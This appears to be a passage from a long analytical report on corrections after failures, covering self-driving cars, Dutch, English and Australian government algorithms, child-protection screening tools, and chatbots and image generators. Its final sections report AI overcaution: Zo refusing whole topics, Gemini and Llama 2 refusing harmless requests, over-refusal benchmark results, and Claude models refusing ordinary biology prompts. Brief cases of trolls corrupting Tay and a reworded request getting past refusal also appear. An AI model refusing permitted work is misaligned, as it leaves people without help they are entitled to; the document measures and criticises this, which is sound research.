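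Koopman wanted Cruise's cars to wait for a person after a collision with a pedestrian, but waiting for a person worked badly for Waymo's cars during a power cut. The two cases differ partly in how often cars need help and how many need it at once. Collisions with pedestrians are rare and seldom happen to dozens of cars at the same time, so a rule to wait after each one would almost never cause a queue, whereas a power cut affects every car in the area. The possible harm also differs, since a car that has just hit someone may be about to kill them, while a car at a dark intersection can usually stop again if another vehicle appears.

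### Waymo and school buses

That same month, Waymo recalled its software because its cars were not cautious enough around school buses. The software, used in 3,067 vehicles, could let them drive past a school bus that was flashing its red lights. American drivers generally have to stop in that situation because children may be crossing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such violations since the start of the school year, including at least five after Waymo updated the software in November to fix the problem.

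Waymo's cars committed more violations in Austin after the recall, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. This looks like undercorrection. The school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were picking up and dropping off children, a minor interim restriction of a few hours a day, but the company kept operating.

In the same month, Waymo's cars were too cautious at dark traffic lights and not cautious enough around school buses. Making them more cautious in general could have prevented some of the bus violations but worsened the gridlock at the lights, so the two problems needed separate fixes.

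### Crash rates and the cost of waiting

These incidents are weak evidence of whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers overall. In a 2025 study, Kristofer Kusano and other Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer that caused serious injury or death. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer claims for bodily injury. Older, less favourable figures, such as Cummings's figure of about twice as many rear-end collisions, covered several companies' cars running earlier software.

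The comparisons are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, even allowing for the company's interest in the result. They cover too few miles so far to show much about deaths. About 1.2 people are killed per 100 million miles driven in the US, so average human drivers would have caused fewer than one death over the distance that Kusano and colleagues studied. A fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the human average.

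In 2017, before any of these results existed, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organisation RAND compared allowing self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In every scenario modelled in their report, *The Enemy of Good*, earlier release saved more lives over the long run, and in many the difference was more than half a million lives.

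If crashes kill 40,000 people a year and cars that are 10% safer do a tenth of the driving, they save 400 lives a year, so delaying them by a decade would mean 4,000 more deaths. RAND's much larger totals depend on the cars spreading widely and improving faster because they are on the road. That is plausible, but an early disaster could also make the public reject the technology or make a company give up. The model is now mainly of historical interest for Waymo, whose cars seem to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers, but it could still matter for a new company whose cars are only slightly safer.

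### Missing miles

An incident report rarely includes the number of miles driven without an incident. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The cars may have braked too suddenly, or they may have spent a lot of time in traffic. Judging whether Uber's cars were unusually dangerous would require their mileage and a comparison with human drivers on the same roads.

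One accident is too few to estimate a rate precisely, even when the mileage is known. The October 2023 crash was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, which is consistent with a true rate from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. Cruise's chief executive called the crash extremely rare when he justified keeping the fleet on the road, but the company had too little data to know that.

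The same problem affects the school-bus violations. Nineteen violations would be alarming if Waymo's cars had met 100 stopped buses, but much less so with 100,000. Regulators could ask for the number of these encounters as well as the number of failures, and for how many remote requests each car makes and how long it waits for an answer.

Crashes that a self-driving car avoids are even harder to count, because nobody files a report when a car brakes in time. If a regulator or company takes the cars off the road, any extra injuries among passengers who switch to human drivers also go uncounted. The injury comparisons for Waymo's cars in 2025 suggest that the number of these extra injuries could be substantial. Taking Uber's cars off the road in 2018 probably sacrificed little safety, because they needed a human to prevent a crash that the Volvo's standard brakes might have avoided.

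## Inquiries and trials of government algorithms

When an algorithm helps decide benefits, exam grades or visits from social workers, its mistakes are less visible than a car crash. The people it harms may not know it was involved, and officials may deny for years that anything is wrong. Official inquiries eventually explained two such failures, in the Netherlands and Australia, in great detail. England withdrew its exam-grading model within four days. Oregon dropped a child-protection tool after reporters criticised a different one. A randomised trial in Colorado gives some idea of what such tools can do.

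### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In spring 2013, Dutch television reported that gangs were bringing people from Bulgaria to register at Dutch addresses, claim benefits and leave with the money. The tax authority, which ran the benefits system, paid applicants first and checked their claims later. The known losses were only a few million euros, but the public was furious and politicians promised to get tough. The tax authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud. It also used a model that scored benefit applications by risk, so that staff could check the highest-scoring ones.

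Most of the parents this regime caught had nothing to do with gangs. Investigators who suspected a childminding agency sometimes stopped the allowances of all its customers. Officials also read the law to mean that a parent who couldn't account for part of the childcare costs had no right to any allowance. For example, a parent might receive €10,000 towards a bill of €12,000, but be able to prove that she had paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. She would have to repay the full €10,000.

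The affair was therefore itself an overcorrection. Demanding a year's allowance back over a missing receipt did not address the fraud of 2013, whereas checking new applicants' addresses before paying them would have. The strict reading of the law predated the fraud, but it did much more damage once officials were looking for reasons to suspect people.

Later limits on risk models address only part of this. The tax authority's model treated the lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The data protection authority ruled this discriminatory, and the tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. The same year, a court halted SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because the government disclosed too little about how it worked. According to Inspectie belastingen, toeslagen en douane's *In gesprek over herstel* (2024), the government created a new inspectorate partly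 because of the affair and the tax authority's register of suspected fraud.

These measures address discrimination and secrecy. But the model only influenced whom staff would check, and even a perfectly fair model would have sent some parents to officials who demanded everything back. The highest administrative court addressed the size of the debts in October 2019, when it abandoned the all-or-nothing reading of the law.

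### Compensating the parents

The first compensation plan came from a committee led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner. It recommended returning the withheld allowances with an extra 25%, plus €500 for each half-year of delay and the parents' costs, according to the Dutch tax publisher Nextens. Calculating these amounts for each family was slow. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the hunt for fraud had violated basic principles of the rule of law. A week later, the cabinet promised each victim €30,000. According to Nextens, the tax authority then knew of about 9,000 victims, and the responsible state secretary expected the payment to be enough for about half of those affected.

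Applicants had to pass only a "light check", and anyone entitled to less than €30,000 could keep the difference, according to the magazine LINDA. In 2020, the government expected to help somewhat more than 20,000 parents at a cost of about €500 million, but about 70,000 people applied. By the end of 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 victims and spent €6.9 billion, according to its answers to parliament in Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). It had made €11.6 billion available, about 23 times the original estimate. Only about €1.7 billion of the spending was basic compensation. The rest included further damages, parents' debts and the cost of running the operation.

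The light check rejected 14,805 parents whom officials recognised as victims after a full review, about a third of all recognised victims. It may also have accepted many people who were not victims. In June 2026, the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). NRC found that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, which delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026).

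Sandra Palmen, the state secretary now responsible, rejects this account in the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). Part of the dispute is about parents who may have counted as victims because the benefits office could not show that it had written to them before stopping their allowance. Palmen argues that the postal records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how a parent replied. She says only a new review of every case could settle the matter, but refuses to order one because it would cause distress and delay.

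If NRC is right, the mistaken payments came to at least €600 million, which is only about 5% of the €11.6 billion cost. The delays are harder to excuse, because the flat payment was meant to prevent them. Courts ordered the compensation office to decide a case by a set date 17,937 times, and it missed the date 14,083 times. By June 2026, more than 20,000 parents had applied for further damages. Palmen wrote that the original committee for these claims would have needed at least another 10 to 20 years. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026), one foundation that handles these claims was settling about 300 a month in September 2026, but needed to settle at least 675 a month to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027.

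A flat payment was a reasonable interim response, since the state had wronged these parents and could not quickly work out by how much. But it replaced very little of the slow work, because the government paid people without a proper check and then reviewed nearly all of them afterwards. Only 3,337 recognised victims gave up their full review after receiving the money. For about 60% of recognised victims, the full review ended with exactly €30,000, so for many of them it added nothing.

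The ministry has since become somewhat stricter. Under a policy that the Ministerie van Financiën described in March 2026, officials using standard amounts no longer presume further damage if a parent repaid less than €2,000 a year for one or two years, unless the parent provides more evidence. Since 2013, Dutch policy has moved from paying too easily to accusing too easily, and then perhaps back to paying too easily.

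### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020, the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and rank the students in each subject. According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), these estimates would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest grade, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day.

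Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to adjust the grades. For each subject at each school, the model predicted how many students would get each grade. It based this on the school's past results, adjusted for whether this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous years' students. It then assigned the grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

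Suppose a school has 20 physics students who are about as strong as their predecessors, of whom 10% got an A and none got an A*. The model would allow two As. If the teacher had estimated one A* and four As, the top student would drop to an A, the second would keep an A, and the next three would drop to a B. The school's past results could not show whether the top student was the best physicist it had ever taught.

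The model lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26%, Tes (2020) reported. Students received the results on 13 August. Many lost university places, and on 17 August the government agreed to use teachers' grades instead. Students whose grade from the model was higher could keep it, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

| Year | Basis for A-level grades in England | Share at A or A* |
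|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Exams | 25.2% |
| 2020, withdrawn | Model | 27.6% |
| 2020, final | Teachers' grade or model's grade, whichever was higher | 38.1% |
| 2021 | Teachers' grades | 44.3% |
| 2022 | Exams, with deliberately generous grading | 35.9% |
| 2023 | Exams, close to the 2019 standard | 26.5% |

Ofqual had defended the model's accuracy. When it tested the model on results from 2019, the prediction was within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But one grade can decide whether a student gets into university. The test also ranked students by their actual exam results, which nobody had in 2020, so the model was probably less accurate that year.

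The evidence on unfairness to poorer students is mixed. Carr (2020) reported in Schools Week that their grades fell more than those of better-off students. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) adds that this was true of lower grades, while better-off students lost more at A and A*. The problem with small classes was clearer. No model could predict their grades reliably, so Ofqual relied more on teachers' optimistic grades there. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so they were more likely to benefit.

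Dropping the model addressed the students' main complaint, that their school's past results had determined their grades. It also brought back the inflated and inconsistent grades that the model was supposed to prevent. Dropping it was probably the best choice in August 2020, because universities were filling their places that week and nobody could have designed and tested a better model in time.

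The decision for 2021 is harder to defend, because the government had months to find something between a model that overruled teachers and no statistical adjustment at all. After cancelling exams again in January, it announced that it would trust teachers rather than algorithms. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a model after seeing it err, may have contributed. Schools had to keep evidence for their grades and exam boards checked samples, but the share of top grades still rose by another six percentage points.

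The return to normal grading was better planned. In September 2021, Ofqual announced that grades in 2022 would fall roughly midway between those of 2019 and 2021, and return close to the earlier standard in 2023. Students knew this plan in advance, but those who took exams in 2023 competed for some jobs and courses with people who had been graded more leniently.

### Robodebt and the averaging of income

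Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported earnings with their tax records and demanded repayment from those it identified as overpaid. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, an Australian trade publication.

The tax records gave a person's income for a whole year or period of employment, but welfare payments depended on income in each fortnight. Robodebt estimated fortnightly income by spreading the total evenly over the period. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly receives benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, the income is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100,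 the scheme would calculate an overpayment of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total, although the person owes nothing. To prove this, the person might have to find payslips from several years earlier.

In 2020, the government agreed to cancel debts based on income averaging, and the prime minister apologised. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. According to a summary by the financial regulator APRA (2024), the commission found that the scheme's results were inaccurate and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. In the report's preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, the commissioner called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

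Averaging a year's income would have been just as unlawful if a clerk had done it by hand, so later rules can be tested by whether they would also have stopped a clerk from doing it. The change to income reporting in December 2020 easily passes this test. Since then, recipients have reported wages when their employer pays them, and the welfare agency can use payroll data that employers send to the tax office each payday. The agency therefore has much less reason to guess how income was spread over the year.

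The Robodebt Royal Commission's 57 recommendations address both the cause of the failure and automation in general. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* lists an overhaul of debt recovery, a time limit on recovering old debts and a proper response to tribunal decisions, all of which would also have constrained a clerk making the decisions by hand. The commission also recommended a consistent legal framework for automation and a body to monitor automated decisions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. An amendment to the Privacy Act that takes effect on 10 December 2026 is more general still. It requires organisations to state in their privacy policies when they use computer programs to make important decisions about people, but a welfare agency could meet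 this requirement while still averaging people's income.

But automation also contributed to the harm. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that removing the human element from Robodebt was "a key factor in the harm it did". A clerk working through files one at a time would have raised far fewer false debts, and might have noticed that people kept disproving them. General rules on automation are useful if they require someone to check that a calculation is lawful before a computer repeats it 400,000 times. A rule that only put a person at the end of the process would be much weaker, and could delay correct payments as well as false debts.

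There are also signs of undercorrection. After the report, Community Legal Centres Australia pointed out that debt letters still explained little and that some decisions to suspend payments were still automated.

### Law, responsibility and outcomes

The Royal Commission received more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, which allowed it to establish that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. An experiment could not have revealed this warning. It also could not have justified the scheme, because the debts would have been unlawful however much money they raised.

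An inquiry is much less useful for finding out whether people would be better off without an algorithm, because it hears mostly from people the system harmed and has no comparison group. This matters little for Robodebt but a great deal for child protection, where social workers without an algorithm also miss abused children and investigate innocent families. Only a randomised trial can reliably separate the effect of an algorithm from everything else that changes.

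### Oregon's decision

When someone reports that a child may be in danger, an American child-protection agency has to decide quickly whether to investigate. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 to help with this decision. The tool uses government records to score each report from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Oregon introduced a tool inspired by it in 2018.

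In spring 2022, the Associated Press reported on Carnegie Mellon University research that found the Allegheny tool had initially flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation. A few weeks later, Oregon told staff that it would stop using its own tool at the end of June. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that Oregon had designed its tool differently, using only child-welfare records and including a "fairness correction" intended to reduce racial bias. The findings about the Allegheny tool were therefore weak evidence about Oregon's.

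The timing suggests that the report influenced Oregon but doesn't prove it. Officials said they had long considered changing the process and had done "extensive analysis", though they declined to describe any disparities they had found. They replaced the algorithm with Structured Decision Making, a standard procedure that many other agencies use. Oregon may have had good reasons that it didn't disclose, but without knowing them, nobody outside the agency can judge whether the decision was proportionate.

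The evidence from Allegheny has also become more favourable. Allegheny County's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* links to responses in which the county and the Carnegie Mellon researchers objected to inaccuracies in the AP's reporting. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Before the tool, staff were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving a white child. The tool reduced that gap by 3.3 points and cut the gap in removals from home by about half.

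This can be true even if the tool, used alone, would flag too many Black families. Critics compared the tool's recommendations with the decisions of staff using it, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared staff who had the tool with staff who did not. A county choosing whether to keep a tool needs the second comparison. But two of the three researchers lead the research programme behind such tools, so an independent replication would be valuable.

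### The Colorado trial

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to the county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For about half of households, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting whether the child would be placed in foster care within two years. They saw no score for the other households. Households that were reported again stayed in the same group.

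The score summarised the family's history but did not include the new allegation, which the team had to judge for itself. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of cases where they could see it. The researchers then used statewide hospital records to track what happened to the children, combining six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm.

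| Outcome | Without the score | Change with the score | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0 (by definition) | −0.05 standard deviations | 0.046 |
| Injury admissions per 100 children | 16.6 | −3.4 (21%) | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per 100 children | 54.3 | −6.9 (13%) | 0.112 |
| Visits involving drugs or alcohol per 100 children | 7.9 | −3.4 (44%) | 0.063 |
| Children in the worst 1% of the index | 1.5% | −0.9 percentage points (about 60%) | 0.004 |

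The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the score had no effect. The results all point in the same direction, but most of the *p*-values are close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. For injuries, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 43% to an increase of about 2%. The researchers had specified the six kinds of visit in advance but not how they would combine them, and they had not planned the analysis of the worst 1%. The trial is good evidence that the tool did not make children less safe, and moderate evidence that it made them safer.

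Teams that could see the score did not investigate more families, or more of those with high scores, than teams that could not. They seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. The children they chose not to investigate had fewer worrying hospital visits afterwards than equivalent children in the other group, and investigators found injuries more often in the children they did visit. Their notes also mentioned custody, siblings and recent changes more often. Having the family's history in a single number may have left more time to discuss the new allegation.

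The benefits probably depended on letting people overrule the score. Grimon and Mills estimate that an algorithm selecting the highest-scoring 30% of children for investigation would have chosen more Hispanic and low-income families than social workers did on their own. They found no sign that this would have protected those children better.

### Fairness and other places

Critics of these tools worry that an algorithm trained on past decisions will repeat the prejudice in them. The Colorado results on race are encouraging but tentative. When teams did not have the score, they were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-average scores than other children with similar scores. The difference almost disappeared when teams had the score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23.

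Gaps in harm between advantaged and disadvantaged children also seemed to shrink by 50% to 80%, but the trial was too small to rule out no change. An earlier draft had reported a highly significant result, which the researchers withdrew after finding an error in how they had used their statistics software. The correction is a reason to put little weight on any single finding about fairness.

The Colorado results may not apply elsewhere. The county's population is 92% white and richer than average, and it investigates about 30% of reports, compared with about half nationally. A team makes the decisions there, while many agencies leave them to one or two people. Allegheny also makes investigation the default when a score is very high, which the Colorado tool did not do. Allegheny's results help address the doubt about the Colorado county's mostly white population, since more than half of Allegheny's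 reports involve a Black child, but those results come from a before-and-after comparison.

If Oregon's tool had worked as well as Colorado's, dropping it would have led to about 340 more injury admissions for every 10,000 children reported, but nobody knows whether it worked that well. The Colorado tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and the trial required little more than hiding the score for some families. Oregon could have run a similar trial to get evidence about its own tool before deciding whether to drop it.

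## Tests of chatbots and image generators after their makers tightened them

Developers often restrict chatbots and image generators within days of an embarrassing failure, and outsiders can then find out what the restriction blocks by entering their own requests. At first, mostly reporters did this, each with a list of questions. Since 2023, researchers have used standard sets of prompts, which also let them compare models.

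### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015, the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google Photos had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from applying that label to anything and promised to fix the problem. The New York Times' *Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s* (2023) describes a test of the app eight years later on 44 images. The app found cats and kangaroos, but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the images included all of these animals.

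Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the app's training images had included too few Black people. Blocking the label did not fix that, but it did prevent a repeat of the insult, and few people need to search their photos for gorillas. Margaret Mitchell, who co-founded Google's Ethical AI group and worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while" for this reason. By the threshold formula, blocking a label is right even when a mistake is very unlikely, if the mistake is bad enough and the label is nearly useless.

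This justifies the block but not leaving the fault unrepaired, because the same fault can appear under other labels. Google's Nest security camera later mistook some Black people for animals during internal testing, and Google had to fix it before release. Apple's photo app also couldn't find most primates in the 2023 test. Two years later it confused a writer's late grandmother, who was Black, with a dog, as he recounts in PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025). Apple can't practically block the label "dog", because many customers want to find pictures of their dogs.

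Google may have fixed the underlying image recognition long ago. When the reporters showed a gorilla to Google Lens, the company's image-search tool, it did not name the animal but returned pictures of other gorillas. Google said it had diversified its image collections. But while Google kept the label disabled, nobody outside the company could check whether the fix had worked.

### From Tay to Zo

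Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its users, on Twitter in March 2016. Organised groups fed it racist slogans, which it repeated, and Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. Its successor, Zo, appeared on the messaging app Kik that December. Zo would not discuss politics, Brexit or Black Lives Matter, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft's New Chatbot Zo Won't Talk Politics or Racism*.

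Quartz's *Microsoft’s politically correct chatbot is even worse than its racist one* describes a reporter's chats with Zo over more than a year. Zo responded sympathetically to "I get bullied sometimes" but refused to talk about religion when told "I get bullied sometimes for being Muslim." It also brushed off a mention of a bar mitzvah but accepted one of going to church on Sunday. Microsoft had designed Zo to sound like a teenage girl and appeal to teenagers, so some of the people it rebuffed were probably children talking about their own lives.

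Tay had two weaknesses that had little to do with particular topics. It learned from users immediately, and it had a "repeat after me" function that let anyone dictate a tweet. Pandorabots, a chatbot company, dealt with this kind of problem more directly by having a human supervisor approve anything its bots learned in one conversation before they could use it in others. Its chief executive told Quartz that organised trolls had tried several times to corrupt one of its bots and failed.

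Microsoft may also have changed how Zo learned, which would make the topic blocks a second layer of protection. Even then, they were a poor one, because they stopped harmless conversations without reliably preventing bad ones. Entrepreneur's *Microsoft's 'Zo' Chatbot Picked Up Some Offensive Habits* reported in 2017 that Zo had made offensive remarks despite the blocks, and Microsoft said that no organised group had provoked them. Microsoft softened a few of the blocks soon after Quartz asked for comment, so at least some had been unnecessary.

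### Bing Chat's turn limit

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. In long conversations it sometimes became hostile, and it told one reporter that it loved him. Within two weeks of the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, each a question and a reply. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* said that very long sessions could confuse the model and that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns.

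| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| Early March | 8, then 10 | 120 |
| Mid-March | 20, at first as a test | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft first raised Bing Chat's limits only four days after imposing them. It wrote in *The new Bing and Edge* that users wanted longer chats and that it intended to bring them back. Windows Central's *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session* and Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) report later increases.

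The limit kept users out of the conditions in which the fault appeared but didn't remove the fault. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (April 2023) calls the problem "conversational drift" and says the company was still evaluating other remedies. The New York Times grouped the limit with Google's gorilla block as examples of restricting a feature instead of fixing it. The comparison is a little unfair to Microsoft, because each increase in the limit allowed slightly longer conversations and gave the company evidence for the next increase, whereas Google never let its users see whether the label worked. But Microsoft didn't say what results would justify an increase, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had improved or the company had just become less cautious.

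### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced pictures of Black and Asian people in German uniforms from the Second World War, among other historical mistakes. Google stopped it from making images of people about three weeks after launching the feature. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave the company's explanation. Google had tuned the tool to avoid the failures of earlier image generators, and wanted it to show a range of people when a user asked for football players, for example. The tuning did not account for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests entirely.

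Here the constraint itself caused the failure. Varying the people in a picture is reasonable when the user hasn't specified them, but a model also has to recognise when the request or the historical setting does specify them. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the model had come to "overcompensate in some cases, and be over-conservative in others".

The pause was a crude interim measure that had little downside for anyone but Google. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the pause ended but did not specify which tests the tool would have to pass. Google began to let users generate images of people again that August with a newer model, starting with paying users.

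### Measuring over-refusal

The Quartz reporter's two messages about bullying differed by three words, which made it fairly clear what Zo was reacting to. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) turned this method into a standard test. It contains 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and 200 harmful counterparts. In one pair, the harmless question is how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, and the harmful one is how to kill a person. A good model answers the first and refuses the second. Both sets are necessary because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful questions but be useless.

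The researchers tested two of the models with and without a system prompt, which is standing instructions that a developer puts before the user's message. Nothing else about the models changed, so this comes close to testing a constraint by itself.

| Model in 2023 | Harmless questions fully refused | Harmful questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original safety prompt | 38% | 99.5% |
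| Llama 2, no system prompt | 14% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 97.5% |

The safety prompt made Meta's Llama 2 refuse 60 more of the 250 harmless questions. It also turned four partial refusals of harmful questions into full ones, but Llama 2 never fully answered a harmful question even without the prompt. On this evidence the prompt was excessive, and Meta dropped it after criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others. Mistral's safety prompt looks much better. It added 22 refusals of harmless questions but cut the number of harmful questions the model fully answered from 128 to 7. Whether this kind of constraint is worthwhile therefore depends on how the model behaves without it. But the harmful questions were short and blunt, and Llama 2's prompt might have done more against someone trying to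 trick the model.

XSTest soon became too easy. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) automated the writing of harmless questions that look harmful. One AI model wrote harmful requests and rewrote each into several meant to be harmless, and three other models voted on whether they were. This produced 80,000 prompts. *OR-Bench* also includes a harder set of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused, and 600 harmful prompts as a check.

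| Developer | Earlier model | Hard prompts refused | Later model | Hard prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (March 2023) | 57.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024) | 12.7% |
| Meta | Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 2.1 | 99.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% |

These rates exaggerate the problem, because the researchers chose the hard prompts from those that models had already refused. On the full set, Claude 2.1 refused 73% of prompts. The direction of change is more informative. Most developers loosened their models after a strict start, while Google made its models stricter.

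Across the 32 models, those that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical order. In some cases, loosening a model also made it refuse fewer harmful prompts, and the later GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62% of them. But GPT-4 was much safer than that model and refused about as few harmless prompts, so a developer can improve on one measure without doing worse on the other.

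### Models of 2025 and 2026

The leading models now rarely fail the old trick questions. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google thousands of prompts from over-refusal tests and found the classic tests "close to saturated", meaning they had little left to detect. Jordan also took 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions or code, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of these every time, whereas Zo had refused whole topics.

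Newer tests still find over-refusal. *SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates fresh prompts, found that models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.836, only slightly weaker than in 2024. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models scored 98% to 99% on safety but answered only 78% to 84% of the harmless prompts. Across all the models tested, refusals of harmless prompts were most common for hate and discrimination (16.3%) and sensitive history or politics (13.3%), and much rarer for illegal activities (3.3%). Models' XSTest scores had a weak negative correlation with their scores on the new test, so a good XSTest result is no longer much evidence that a model avoids over-refusal.

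In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of harmless biology research prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7%. There were only 12 such prompts, each tried five times, so the exact percentages mean little, but Opus 4.7 clearly refused nearly all of them. Some other models' refusal rates depended heavily on how the prompts were framed. On the full set, which also includes riskier prompts, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% in the standard version and 86.7% in one of the alternative framings.

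Refusing to help biologists with ordinary work hinders them. But a refusal rate alone can't show whether these refusals are excessive, since the risk of a pandemic justifies a much stricter threshold than the risk of a rude remark from Zo. Some refusals also come from a separate safety classifier rather than the model, as can happen with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and retraining the model would not remove them.

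### Why refusals spread to harmless requests

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals. Suppose 1,000 of the training examples contain the word "kill" and 990 of them are harmful. A model that refuses whenever it meets the word will be right on 99% of these examples, so training would do little to teach it a subtler rule. But most users who write "kill" are asking about something harmless, such as how to kill weeds, pass the time or stop a computer program, and the model would refuse them too.

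Röttger and colleagues call this lexical overfitting and think it probably caused the refusals they found. They could not confirm this because neither Meta nor Mistral had published its training data, but the pattern of errors fits their explanation. Llama 2 often recognised that a question was about a video game and still refused, saying it could not help with killing in a game or in real life. The usual remedy is to add contrasting examples to the training data, so that a single word no longer predicts the right response.

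Refusal training would have a problem even with better examples. It teaches a model either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, usually by guessing the user's intent. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe asking OpenAI's o3 model for the electrical specifications needed to set off a firework compound from a distance. The model answered fully when the request was phrased like an engineering exercise but refused outright when the wording was slightly more suspicious, although both versions asked for the same information. A model trained this way can be too strict with honest users who word their requests clumsily and too lenient with dishonest users who word them carefully.

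### Judging the answer instead of the request

Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-5 by a different method, which they call safe-completions. During training, a grader scores each answer from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*), and the reward is *h* × *s*. An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers a useful alternative.

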